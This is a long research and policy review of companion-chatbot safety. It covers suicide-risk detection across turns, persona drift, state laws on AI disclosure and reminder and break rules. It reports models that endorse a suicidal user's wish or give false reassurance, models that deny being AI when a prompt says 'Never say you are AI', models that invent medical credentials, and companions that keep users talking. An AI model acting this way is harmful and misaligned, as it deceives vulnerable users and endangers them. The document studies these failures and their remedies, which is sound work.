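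Two other 2026 experiments that Peart and colleagues describe dealt directly with suicide. In one, Jueqiao Liu's team gave three assistants the same user messages in different forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they saw each message separately, 50.0% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 87.5% when one prompt contained them all. Conversation history helped very little. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider every earlier statement, which may explain some of its advantage.

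Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements that did or didn't express suicidal thoughts into real psychotherapy transcripts, after 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably when they appeared later in the conversation. So length does seem to matter, at least over conversations much longer than 21 turns. But in a study by Judd and colleagues, models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after a user had disclosed it several times.

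### Measuring persona drift inside a model

Most tests examine only what a model writes. Lu and colleagues also examined its activations, the numbers a network computes as it generates text. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average across the characters from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how closely the model keeps to its default character.

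Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default character while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The measurements mostly suggest that drift is an immediate response to the user's latest message rather than a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A practical question could bring the model back toward the assistant character. The earlier conversation still matters because it influences what users write next, but the number of turns is a poor measure of risk, since two hours of debugging may cause less drift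 than ten minutes of confiding in the model.

Models were more likely, though not certain, to give harmful answers after moving away from the assistant character. In one experiment, the further a model's first reply was from that character, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The type of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The safety of companion apps, whose characters are meant to be someone other than an assistant, will therefore depend heavily on which character the model plays.

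Lu and colleagues also describe individual conversations that went wrong. Llama responded cautiously at first to a simulated user who was becoming attached to it, then claimed a special bond, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Qwen told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever". These examples show how such a failure can develop, but not how often it happens. Both models are also less capable than those behind the largest products.

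### Pressure from anxious users

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested what happens when a user keeps asking for comfort. They created 50 virtual patients and had each one talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. In one version, the patient followed a script that gradually became more demanding, and in the other, it adapted each message to exploit weaknesses in the model's last reply. A conversation ended as soon as the model crossed a boundary, for example by guaranteeing that nothing bad would happen, taking on the role of a therapist, or presenting itself as the patient's only support.

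The models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of the scripted conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. They took an average of 9.21 turns to do so with the script but only 4.64 when the patient adapted. About half of the failures were false reassurance, such as telling a frightened person that they would definitely be fine. People with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek certainty again and again, and each reassurance can strengthen the habit.

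A constant 10% chance of failure at each turn would produce at least one failure in about 88% of 20-turn conversations, so the high totals don't prove that the models' safeguards weakened. The scripted patients also became more demanding as the conversations went on. The difference between the two versions is more informative, because the models failed in half the time when the user targeted a model's weak points. As with persona drift, the content of the user's messages mattered more than the length of the conversation.

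### Remedies

One remedy is to train models on conversations instead of single messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used one copy of a model to teach another. The first copy received all the details of a task in a single message, and the second received them over several turns and learned to match the first copy's answers. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Because they did so without a stronger teacher, the result is good evidence that much of the gap between single-message and multi-turn performance comes from training and isn't a fixed limit of the technology.

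Chen and colleagues did not test the method on users in distress, but a developer could try it on scenarios like those of Peart and colleagues, giving the teacher all five hints together. The developer would also have to include scenarios where a user mentions one late night but is well. Otherwise the model might learn to interrupt ordinary conversations with safety messages.

Repeating earlier information is simpler but less effective. Laban and Hayashi tried it with GPT-4o, which scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when the details arrived gradually. Having the user repeat all the earlier details at every turn raised the score to 65.3, and having the user repeat everything once at the end raised it to 76.6. But in a real product, no one can tell in advance which message will be the last.

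The same experiment also suggests that starting a new chat could help, as long as the important facts carry over. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a single opening message, but 76.6 when it received them all in the last message of an existing conversation. The final message contained everything in both cases, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, probably lowered the second score.

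A separate classifier can read the whole history while the chatbot handles the conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested one that tracks the conversation as it develops. Its labels matched clinicians' almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on the turn at which the risk began. Clinicians also found the starting turn hard to identify. They chose the same one in only 61.3% of the conversations where at least two of them agreed there was risk. Results seemed worse in conversations of 19 turns or more, but there were too few of these to be sure.

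A classifier doesn't have to please the user or stay in character, so it should be protected from some of the pressures on the chatbot. It can still miss things that the chatbot's own model catches, as one did with an Ash user's private code in Stamatis and colleagues' study.

Developers can also limit drift inside the model. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, although in practice it sets a minimum. At selected layers of the network, it updates the activations h as follows:

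h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the bracket equals −3, so the method adds three units of v and raises the position to 5. If the position is above 5, the method changes nothing.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make Qwen and Llama adopt harmful personas, without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the attached user with capping applied, Llama treated the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. But capping requires access to the model's internals, so an operator that rents a model through an ordinary developer interface couldn't use it. It might also interfere with legitimate role-play, because it pulls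 every character toward the assistant persona.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

Nine months after OpenAI warned about long conversations, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced two changes. The company had trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request. It had also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry information about serious risk from one conversation to another. A separate model writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

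The company reported how much the share of safe replies rose on its own difficult test cases. The last column below is calculated from those figures. For example, a rate that rose by 50% can't have started above 66.7%, or it would now exceed 100%.

| Test | Reported improvement in safe replies | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 66.7% |
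| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86.2% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 71.9% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 65.8% |

Before the update, then, ChatGPT failed in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rates of safe replies would have been lower still.) Readers can infer much less about how many failures remain because OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, as with the 65% fall it reported in October 2025. An improvement of 50% could be a rise in safe replies from 20% to 30%, which leaves 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe.

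In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most summaries had a small flaw, or that most were perfect and a few were badly wrong. If every summary had scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1. Errors matter because a mistaken note about someone's suicidal intent can affect later conversations. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

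Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June and July, after this announcement, and it still met the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations with scattered hints. The results are compatible because OpenAI had worked on acute danger, while the hints in the Oxford study stopped short of a crisis. The Oxford team also used the developer interface, without the protections of the ChatGPT app. GPT-6 Astra later improved on whole-conversation tests, but those also concern self-harm. A user who asks for help with dinner and mentions in passing that they are sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding friends may still get help only with dinner.

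### Session limits and memory limits

The final text of California's SB 1119, as reproduced by GovBuddy, appears to let an operator turn on memory between conversations by default for users aged 16 and 17, but only with effective guardrails against "the risk of degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The operator can prevent the chatbot from using memory to revisit high-risk topics, or adopt "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations". For younger children, memory stays off unless a parent changes the setting.

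The default time limits for all minors should prevent some of the very long sessions that OpenAI warned about, but an hour per session still leaves enough time for safety problems to develop. A teenager who sends one message a minute will reach 60 turns in that hour, nearly three times the length of the conversations in the Oxford study. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with virtual patients, problems usually appeared in fewer than ten turns. None of these experiments tested a time limit directly.

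A break may also leave the conversation history in place. The act lets users aged 16 and 17 return to a stored chat, as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The model then rereads that history, including any bad replies it gave before the break. Starting a new chat would remove those replies, but it would also remove the user's earlier warning signs unless the system had some form of memory.

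An earlier version of the bill would have made this loss much more likely. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June text, describes a default "ephemeral mode" that would have required operators to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot keep them. If a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday and asked a related question on Thursday, the chatbot would have had no record of the first conversation. Lawmakers later dropped the deletion rule.

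The final act's exemption for safety information could allow summaries like OpenAI's safety summaries, but the act doesn't expressly require them. A company that keeps nothing between chats would comply with the memory rule but could miss a danger that builds up over a week. New York's second law has no exemption for safety information, so using the same summaries for minors could be illegal there from January.

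## Tests of whether chatbot characters admit to being AI

Washington's chatbot law gives operators three duties about identity. They must show a notice that the chatbot is not human, take reasonable measures to stop it from contradicting the notice when a user asks directly, and take reasonable measures to stop it from doing so in anything else it writes. Ordinary code can display the notice, but the other two duties depend on the model.

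An earlier version of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required operators to "prohibit and prevent" claims to be human and did not mention reasonable measures, so one false answer among millions of truthful ones could have been a violation. Gluck points out that Washington's ban goes further than California's SB 243 and Oregon's act, which rely on notices. California's SB 1119 will add a similar ban for children in July 2027.

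Colorado may require chatbots to give a truthful answer as well as forbidding a false one. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require operators to give adults the AI disclosure whenever they ask whether the chatbot is human. A character that replies "I'm whoever you need me to be" has not claimed to be human, so the reply might be lawful in Washington. It would not satisfy Colorado's draft unless the app displayed the disclosure next to it.

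### Why a character may deny being an AI

Models learn from text written by people, and in that text almost anyone who answers "are you human?" is human. Post-training teaches a model to identify itself as an AI, but mainly in its default role as an assistant. When a system prompt gives the model a name, an age and a childhood, claiming to be human becomes a natural continuation again. An instruction to stay in character makes that claim more likely, even if the character's author only wanted a good story.

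The question can also be hard to interpret. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about identity from questions about role. "Are you a human?" is about identity, and an AI has only one truthful answer. "Are you my girlfriend?" is about a role that a program can play, so it can say yes and still be truthful about being an AI. "Are you real?" doesn't fit neatly into either group. A user might ask it because they have begun to wonder whether they are talking to a person, or because their character in a role-play has just met a ghost.

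People who doubt that they are talking to a human often don't ask directly. For *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, 784 people in 49 countries read or heard the end of a conversation and gave the message they would send next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 30.9% of the messages asked directly. Another 18.0% asked about the other party's life, such as "Are you married?", and 10.7% asked for a demonstration, such as a video call. No explicit question appeared in 37.3%, partly because some participants had not followed the instructions.

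If a user asks a chatbot whether it is married and it answers "Yes, for eleven years," the user will reasonably conclude that it is human, even though it hasn't said so. Washington's ban on output that conflicts with the notice that the chatbot is AI probably covers such a reply, at least when the conversation isn't obviously fiction. A safeguard that responds only to direct questions about whether the chatbot is AI would miss it.

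### A question for a lighthouse keeper

Suppose a woman in Seattle has spent an hour writing a story with a chatbot character named Tomas, a lighthouse keeper in 1893. Tomas's author has told the model never to break character. After Tomas describes how his brother drowned, she types, "Are you real?"

"As real as the rock under this tower" would suit the story, but it misleads the user if she has started to wonder whether Tomas is real. A compliant reply might be: "I'm an AI, and Tomas is a character I'm playing. The lamp is still out, if you'd like to go on." This briefly interrupts the story just after the drowning, when she may have been most absorbed. If she only meant the question as part of the story, she can say so and continue.

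Suppose a user playing a shipwrecked sailor grabs Tomas, the chatbot's character, by the coat and asks, "Are you a man or a ghost?" The obvious answer, "A man, same as you", is literally a claim to be human in reply to a user's question, and Washington's act has no exception for fiction. An operator could argue that the user plainly wasn't in doubt about talking to an AI, and that reasonable measures need not catch such a line. The model can also avoid the problem by answering, "Did you ever know a ghost to have hands this cold?", which continues the scene without claiming to be human.

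Developers could therefore train a model to judge whether a character or the user is asking. The sailor's question belongs to the story, but a bare "are you real?" may come from the user. If the model can't tell, it should disclose that it is an AI, because an unnecessary disclosure interrupts the story for a sentence or two, while a false answer deceives the user about who they have been confiding in.

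### What the tests found

In 2021, Gros, Li and Yu published the R-U-A-Robot dataset, with more than 2,500 phrasings of "Are you a robot?", and trained classifiers to recognise the question. *RealityTest* notes that they were working with systems older than today's chatbots, such as Alexa. A current language model usually understands the question without help, but its persona strongly affects the answer.

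Personas also affect whether people believe a chatbot is human when they don't ask it. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 Turing test, judges held live text conversations and tried to identify the human. Models passed for human more often when given a persona prompt. That experiment measured whether people were fooled, while more recent studies have measured whether a model discloses that it is an AI.

Gausen and colleagues tested six text models, asking each one 20 versions of the identity question under 35 system prompts, with ten repetitions. As ordinary assistants, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. With a prompt as simple as "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old", most disclosed it less than half the time. When the prompt also told the model not to say it was an AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

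*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found a similar result with three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The researchers instructed each model to keep up a human persona, then asked it five questions, 20 times each. In one of the questions, they told the model that deceiving people with AI was unethical and that it should admit what it was. No model admitted to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

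Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open models the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician, and asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. Any acknowledgement of being an AI counted as disclosure. Because Diep did not ask the models directly whether they were AI, this is closer to a test of Washington's duty to avoid conflicting output than of its duty about direct questions.

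| Test | Instructions to the model | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Diep, 16 open models | No persona, or an AI assistant | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Same models | A human professional | 36.2% |
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | A helpful assistant | Nearly 100% for most |
| Same models | A named human character | Under 50% for most |
| Same models | The character, told not to say it is an AI | Under 1.5% |
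| *RealityTest*, best text and speech models | No role | 75% to 91% |
| Same models | A role, with nothing about identity | 52% to 78% |
| Same models | The role, and "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, three models | Keep up a human persona | 0% |

Models differ widely in how often they disclose that they are AI, which suggests that developers can influence this behaviour. When *RealityTest* gave 17 text models a role and asked them directly whether they were AI, disclosure ranged from 8% to 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while Google's models were among the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time, and its later GPT-5.1 disclosed 86%. Companies have released newer models since these tests, so an operator would have to test the model it uses.

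The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in the text results (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time for some phrasings. A company that tests only "Are you an AI?" could therefore badly misjudge how its chatbot answers real users.

*RealityTest* and Gausen and colleagues both count evasive answers as failures, so a model that discloses 8% of the time may be dodging the question in many of the other cases rather than claiming to be human. An operator checking compliance with Washington's ban would need the share of replies that claim to be human, which will be lower than the failure rate. The disclosure rate is the better measure for Colorado's draft.

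The averages also cover more than companion chatbots. *RealityTest* based its roles on 356 reports of people who had been unsure whether they were talking to an AI. Of these reports, 277 involved customer service and seven involved AI companions or therapy. Users of a companion app normally know at the start that it is an AI, though they may become less sure over time. Models disclosed that they were AI less often in scenarios such as scams and online dating, where the deception does more harm, than in customer service.

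Voice chatbots may disclose that they are AI less often than text chatbots. The six speech models in *RealityTest* disclosed between 10% and 57% of the time. *RealityTest* tested four models in both speech and text, and all four disclosed less often in speech, by 1 to 10 percentage points, although the spoken and written questions were different. However, Gausen and colleagues had found that GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text. A phone call also has no screen for a banner. For voice-only products, Colorado's draft would require an audio disclosure at intervals and every time a minor asks whether the chatbot is human.

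### Fixes, and whether they survive long role-play

The simplest fix is a platform rule in the system prompt that applies to every character, but placing the rule first doesn't guarantee that a model will give it priority. Gausen and colleagues began their prompts with "Always disclose you are AI when asked", and models still disclosed less than 25% of the time when a later instruction contradicted it.

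A similar rule worked better when nothing in the prompt directly contradicted it. In a second experiment, Diep added one sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions, "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. The more general "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%, so the instruction had to name the behaviour to have a large effect. The effect ranged from a fall of 8 points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another.

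These two results suggest that an operator should remove bad instructions as well as add good ones. A companion platform stores the text that users write to define their characters, so it can search that text for instructions such as "never say you are AI" and delete them before the text reaches the model. An operator that leaves them in place would have difficulty arguing that its measures are reasonable, since the effect of that instruction is now well known.

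Training could make the rule harder to override. Gausen and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, training models against hostile prompts until they treat style and expertise as adjustable but disclosure as fixed. They also warn that a model might learn to repeat "As an AI" throughout its replies, which would satisfy a careless grader but ruin the fiction. The training set would need in-story questions, like the sailor's, where the best reply stays in character. It should also include questions that people have asked. The questions people wrote for *RealityTest* varied more in meaning than questions that mostly came from a language model, with an average distance from one another of 0.85 compared with 0.53, on a scale where identical meanings score 0.

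An output check works outside the character's instructions. One classifier detects identity questions, and another checks whether the draft reply answers them truthfully. Developers can update the check quickly without retraining the model. Ambiguous questions are again the weakness. A classifier given only the words "are you a man or a ghost?" can't identify the speaker as a sailor in the story without some of the preceding text.

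The notice outside the conversation is the most dependable measure because nothing the character says can remove it. But Gausen and colleagues found in January 2026 that the labels on Character.AI and Claude were in small type, and users can stop noticing a label that is always there. Colorado's draft would require text at least as large as the largest on the screen. The researchers also considered a safe word that always triggers disclosure, but rejected it because inexperienced users wouldn't know it and small variations might not work. A visible button marked "Am I talking to a person?" would avoid both problems on a single app, though it wouldn't stop the character from lying to someone who didn't press it.

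Only the notice and the button are certain to work after hours of role-play, because ordinary code displays them. An output check that reads the last few messages should also work, because a longer story barely changes its input, but none of these studies tested one. *RealityTest* provides some evidence on the model's own behaviour. It put its question after 0, 5, 10 or 20 turns with a simulated user. The same model could disclose much more often after 20 turns in one scenario and much less often in another. Disclosure fell worryingly in OpenAI's GPT-Audio models, but there was no general decline.

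Twenty turns is a short conversation for a companion app. Gausen and colleagues tested prompt rules with single questions and Diep used four, so those rules have even less support. An operator that relies on either kind of rule should test it at the end of conversations as long as its users' longest ones, using its real character prompts.

### Characters that claim to be doctors or therapists

A chatbot that falsely claims to hold a professional licence raises the same problem, and the user may also follow its bad advice. Tobey and colleagues list bans on such claims among the common themes of the twelve state laws they reviewed. Colorado's act bans claims in advertising, the interface or the chatbot's output that a licensed health, mental-health or legal professional, or a qualified dietitian, provides or endorses the output, or that the output is equivalent to their services.

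A chatbot can admit to being an AI and still make the claim that Colorado forbids, as when it calls itself "an AI therapist, as good as a licensed one."

Models in Diep's experiment readily invented credentials. When asked where its knowledge came from, one model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also acknowledged uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge in the same conversation, which could make the false biography more convincing. On the first question, models playing the neurosurgeon disclosed that they were AI only 3.8% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the financial adviser. Each role had only one prompt, and the neurosurgeon's described a more distinguished career, so the profession may not explain the gap. An operator would still have to test each professional character separately.

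A ban on every character with a medical title would rule out hospital dramas. The Colorado Department of Law says that its draft, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, is meant to distinguish false representation from role-play and fictional scenarios. However, the August text of the rule doesn't mention role-play and relies on what a reasonable user would believe. The department would consider whether the operator had controls against misleading output and against misleading character names that include words such as "therapist" or "doctor", and whether its advertising was similarly misleading.

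Under that test, a surgeon in a story about a field hospital should be acceptable. A character called "Dr. Lena, licensed therapist" who asks about the user's own panic attacks probably would not be, even with a small label saying the chat is fictional. The case is harder when a user who has been writing the field hospital story asks the surgeon about a lump in her own neck. The character's invented career then becomes a reason to trust real advice, so the model should say that it is an AI without medical training before it answers.

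Telling a model that its role is fictional won't necessarily make it admit to being an AI. When Diep changed "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" in the neurosurgeon prompt, disclosure fell from 22.7% to 12.4%. The user never sees that instruction, so it does nothing to correct a mistaken belief that the character is human.

Colorado's rules were still a draft at the public hearing on October 26, 2026. The department had issued a revised version on October 6, so the August wording may not be final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get the final text only shortly before the rules are due to take effect on January 1. The state had offered to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw argued that this promise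 wouldn't bind later decisions. At the same hearing, EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules. The chatbot act does not depend on the rules, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, so its ban on false representation takes effect on January 1 regardless.

States can also use much older laws. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI under the state's Medical Practice Act, asking the court to stop what it called the unlawful practice of medicine (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). The act allows a court to order a halt without proof of injury, so Pennsylvania doesn't need to find a patient who took a character's advice.

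## Studies of how people respond to AI reminders and break prompts

Unlike a truthful answer to "Are you an AI?", reminders also reach users who never ask, because the app shows the reminders on a schedule or keeps a label on the screen.

The usual interval between required reminders is three hours. New York's first law requires a reminder at least that often, and the reminder must also tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Washington's hourly notice for minors doesn't suggest taking a break, while the notices California and Oregon require every three hours do. Proposals in Virginia are stricter. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the state legislature's technology commission, recommends a permanent label and a break reminder every two hours. Two bills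 it reviewed would have required a pop-up every 30 minutes.

| Rule | AI reminder | Break prompt | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Every three hours, all users | No | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Every three hours, known minors | Yes | In force, but SB 1119 deletes it in January |
| Oregon | Every three hours, minors | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Washington | Every three hours, hourly for minors | No | From January 2027 |
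| Colorado, August draft rules | Permanent label for minors; for adults, daily and then three-hourly, or a permanent label | Not in the disclosure rule | Proposed |
| Federal KIDS Act | Disclosure to users | After three hours, minors | Passed by the House only |

### What counts as three hours

Suppose a woman in Washington chats from 7:00 to 8:30, stops for dinner, and chats again from 9:10 to 10:50. Her reminder is due at 10:00 if the clock runs through dinner, and at 10:40 if it pauses. If any break longer than half an hour resets the clock, she gets no reminder that evening.

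California's reference to "continuing" interactions doesn't make clear how to time an interaction. The Colorado Department of Law draft is more specific. It defines a continuous interaction as one that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity" and lets it span several conversations or chatbot profiles, so switching characters doesn't restart the timer. The draft doesn't define how long a temporary pause can last.

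The definition also doesn't mention devices. A timer in a phone app can't count the hour someone spent on a laptop, so the operator would have to track time on its servers and link it to the user's account. That would create another record of when each person talks to the chatbot, and it wouldn't work for people who aren't logged in.

Colorado's draft would require voice products to give minors an audio notice that is louder than the conversation, which could be jarring if it interrupted a teenager describing a panic attack. The draft allows some judgement about timing, since the department would consider whether notices come at "meaningful points during the user experience".

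Engineers must also decide whether to include the reminder in the text the model reads. If a user asks "what was that?" and the model has no record of the reminder, the character's reply is a guess and may contradict the notice. Including the reminder lets the character answer sensibly, but the character might also write "Ignore that, love, it's only the app", which would breach Washington's rule on conflicting output. One solution is a hidden note telling the model that the user has just seen a reminder and instructing it not to dispute or belittle the reminder. An operator could test that note with simulated users before release.

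### Whether users already know

The case for reminders depends on the assumptions that users forget or misjudge what they are talking to and that being reminded will make them less attached or less easily influenced.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each participant discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that goal. One group saw no label. A second saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, both saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same card and banner, plus the chatbot's instructions.

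At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, including the group that saw no label. Nearly 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing one.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made practically no difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot, whereas revealing the instructions, which told people something they didn't already know, made them rate it about five points colder than the label alone did.

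These conversations were about politics, with an unfamiliar chatbot, and lasted only two to six turns. They show little about children, or about adults who have talked to the same character every night for a year. But they suggest that a companion app's notice might be more informative if it disclosed, for example, any instruction for the character to keep users talking. Most users probably don't know about such instructions, and none of the reminders in the first table mention them.

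A disclosure may have more effect when the chatbot makes it in its own words. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans who rated companion dialogues liked the chatbot less when it described itself as an AI, and had less cognitive trust in it (confidence in its competence). The study didn't report a similar fall in affective trust, the feeling that the chatbot cares. If real users react the same way, such a disclosure might make them more sceptical of a companion's advice without much effect on the emotional bond. But people who are attached to the character may react differently from raters judging someone else's conversation.

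Research on people who use chatbots over longer periods also suggests that people can know a chatbot is a program and still become attached to it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know this but still attribute intentions to the chatbot. Confusion about whether a chatbot is human seems more common in customer service, the setting of most of the reports behind the RealityTest benchmark. California's companion chatbot law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service.

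### The argument that reminders do harm

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or harmful. They cite studies in which people became strongly attached to chatbot companions even though they knew the companions weren't human.

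They also argue that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that users believe it won't judge them, tease them or turn their school against them. Confiding in someone tends to strengthen attachment, so reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could increase the dependence the reminder is meant to reduce. Some evidence supports the idea that people confide more in something that isn't human. Students interviewed for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) described ChatGPT as a low-risk place to open up, and the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* reports that human-like features in counselling chatbots sometimes reduce what people disclose.

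The most serious concern is that reminders could distress users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users find comfort in a companion but are sad that it is artificial. A reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. In the most extreme case, they warn, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died by suicide expressed in a final message. Campos-Castillo also told Higley about two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She said it was unclear whether that interest had led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles had caused both.

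None of this shows that a reminder has harmed anyone. The argument is also in tension with itself, because if users already know they are talking to an AI, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. A reminder could still affect them by bringing an uncomfortable fact to mind, but one person might respond by logging off and calling a friend, and another might despair. Studies of what users know can't show which reaction is more common.

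JCOTS accepts that little causal evidence links chatbot design features to emotional harm, but recommends legislation anyway. It argues that governments waited too long for conclusive evidence about social media while people were being harmed. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but weaker support for any particular measure, especially one that might hurt the people it is meant to protect.

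Making a chatbot seem less human could also matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which those who saw their companion as more human-like also reported that it had more influence on their human relationships. This is a correlation among users, and the trial didn't test reminders.

Researchers disagree most directly about timing. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) criticises SB 243 for focusing on isolated interactions. It proposes telling users at sign-up that the chatbot may change where they look for support, and notifying them again when a conversation moves from a practical task to emotional support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are probably less harmful in less emotional conversations, and that operators may sometimes need to pause them. They would therefore be most cautious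 about reminders when a conversation turns emotional, which is when the first paper proposes the second notification.

### Break prompts

A break prompt suggests something to do, so it doesn't depend on whether users know they are talking to an AI. Designers have tried versions stronger than a line of text. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists one design that interrupts people after 20 minutes with a dialog that makes them choose to exit or continue, and another that gradually obscures the screen after prolonged unintended use.

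*FocusBuddy* (2026), a small study of office habits, shows that the timing of a prompt can matter. Its 20 participants used a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted them to drink and move. Eight complained about prompts that arrived while they were concentrating or in a meeting. One participant ignored two prompts while working on a hard problem, then got up at the third, which came just after the problem was solved. On average, participants rated their agreement that they had paid more attention to their health habits at 3.6 out of 5. This rating is an opinion, so it doesn't measure how much the prompts changed behavior. The results also may not apply to companion chatbots, because leaving a desk is easier than leaving a companion.

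The pet also looked sad when people skipped a prompt, and one participant said this made a ten-minute delay "feel like a penalty". A companion chatbot can use the same pressure to make taking a break unpleasant.

Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions ended every turn with another question. When one man said talking had made him feel better, a natural place to stop, his companion asked him to describe the feeling and added, "I've got all the time for you." Another user's companion asked him to come back that night after studying and report on his day. When a break prompt appears under such a message, the unanswered question from a companion the user likes gives them a reason to keep talking.

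Washington's law will bar chatbots from discouraging minors from taking breaks, but adults there have no equivalent protection. An operator could make the model stop asking questions for a turn or two after a break prompt appears. JCOTS suggests going further and turning follow-up questions off unless the user opts in.

### How many people would see a three-hour reminder

The answer depends on how long people talk to the chatbot. Operators have that information, but JCOTS notes that technology companies guard their data closely. The table below uses invented average session lengths to show how much the interval matters. It assumes that a session is equally likely to end in any minute, however long it has lasted.

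| Average session | Sessions lasting over one hour | Over two hours | Over three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8% | 0.03% | Below 0.001% |
| 30 minutes | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 60 minutes | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.0% |

If sessions average 30 minutes, about one in 400 would reach the three-hour reminder. Someone who had one session a day would have about a 60% chance of seeing at least one reminder in a year. Real use is probably more uneven, with a few people having most of the very long sessions and many never having one.

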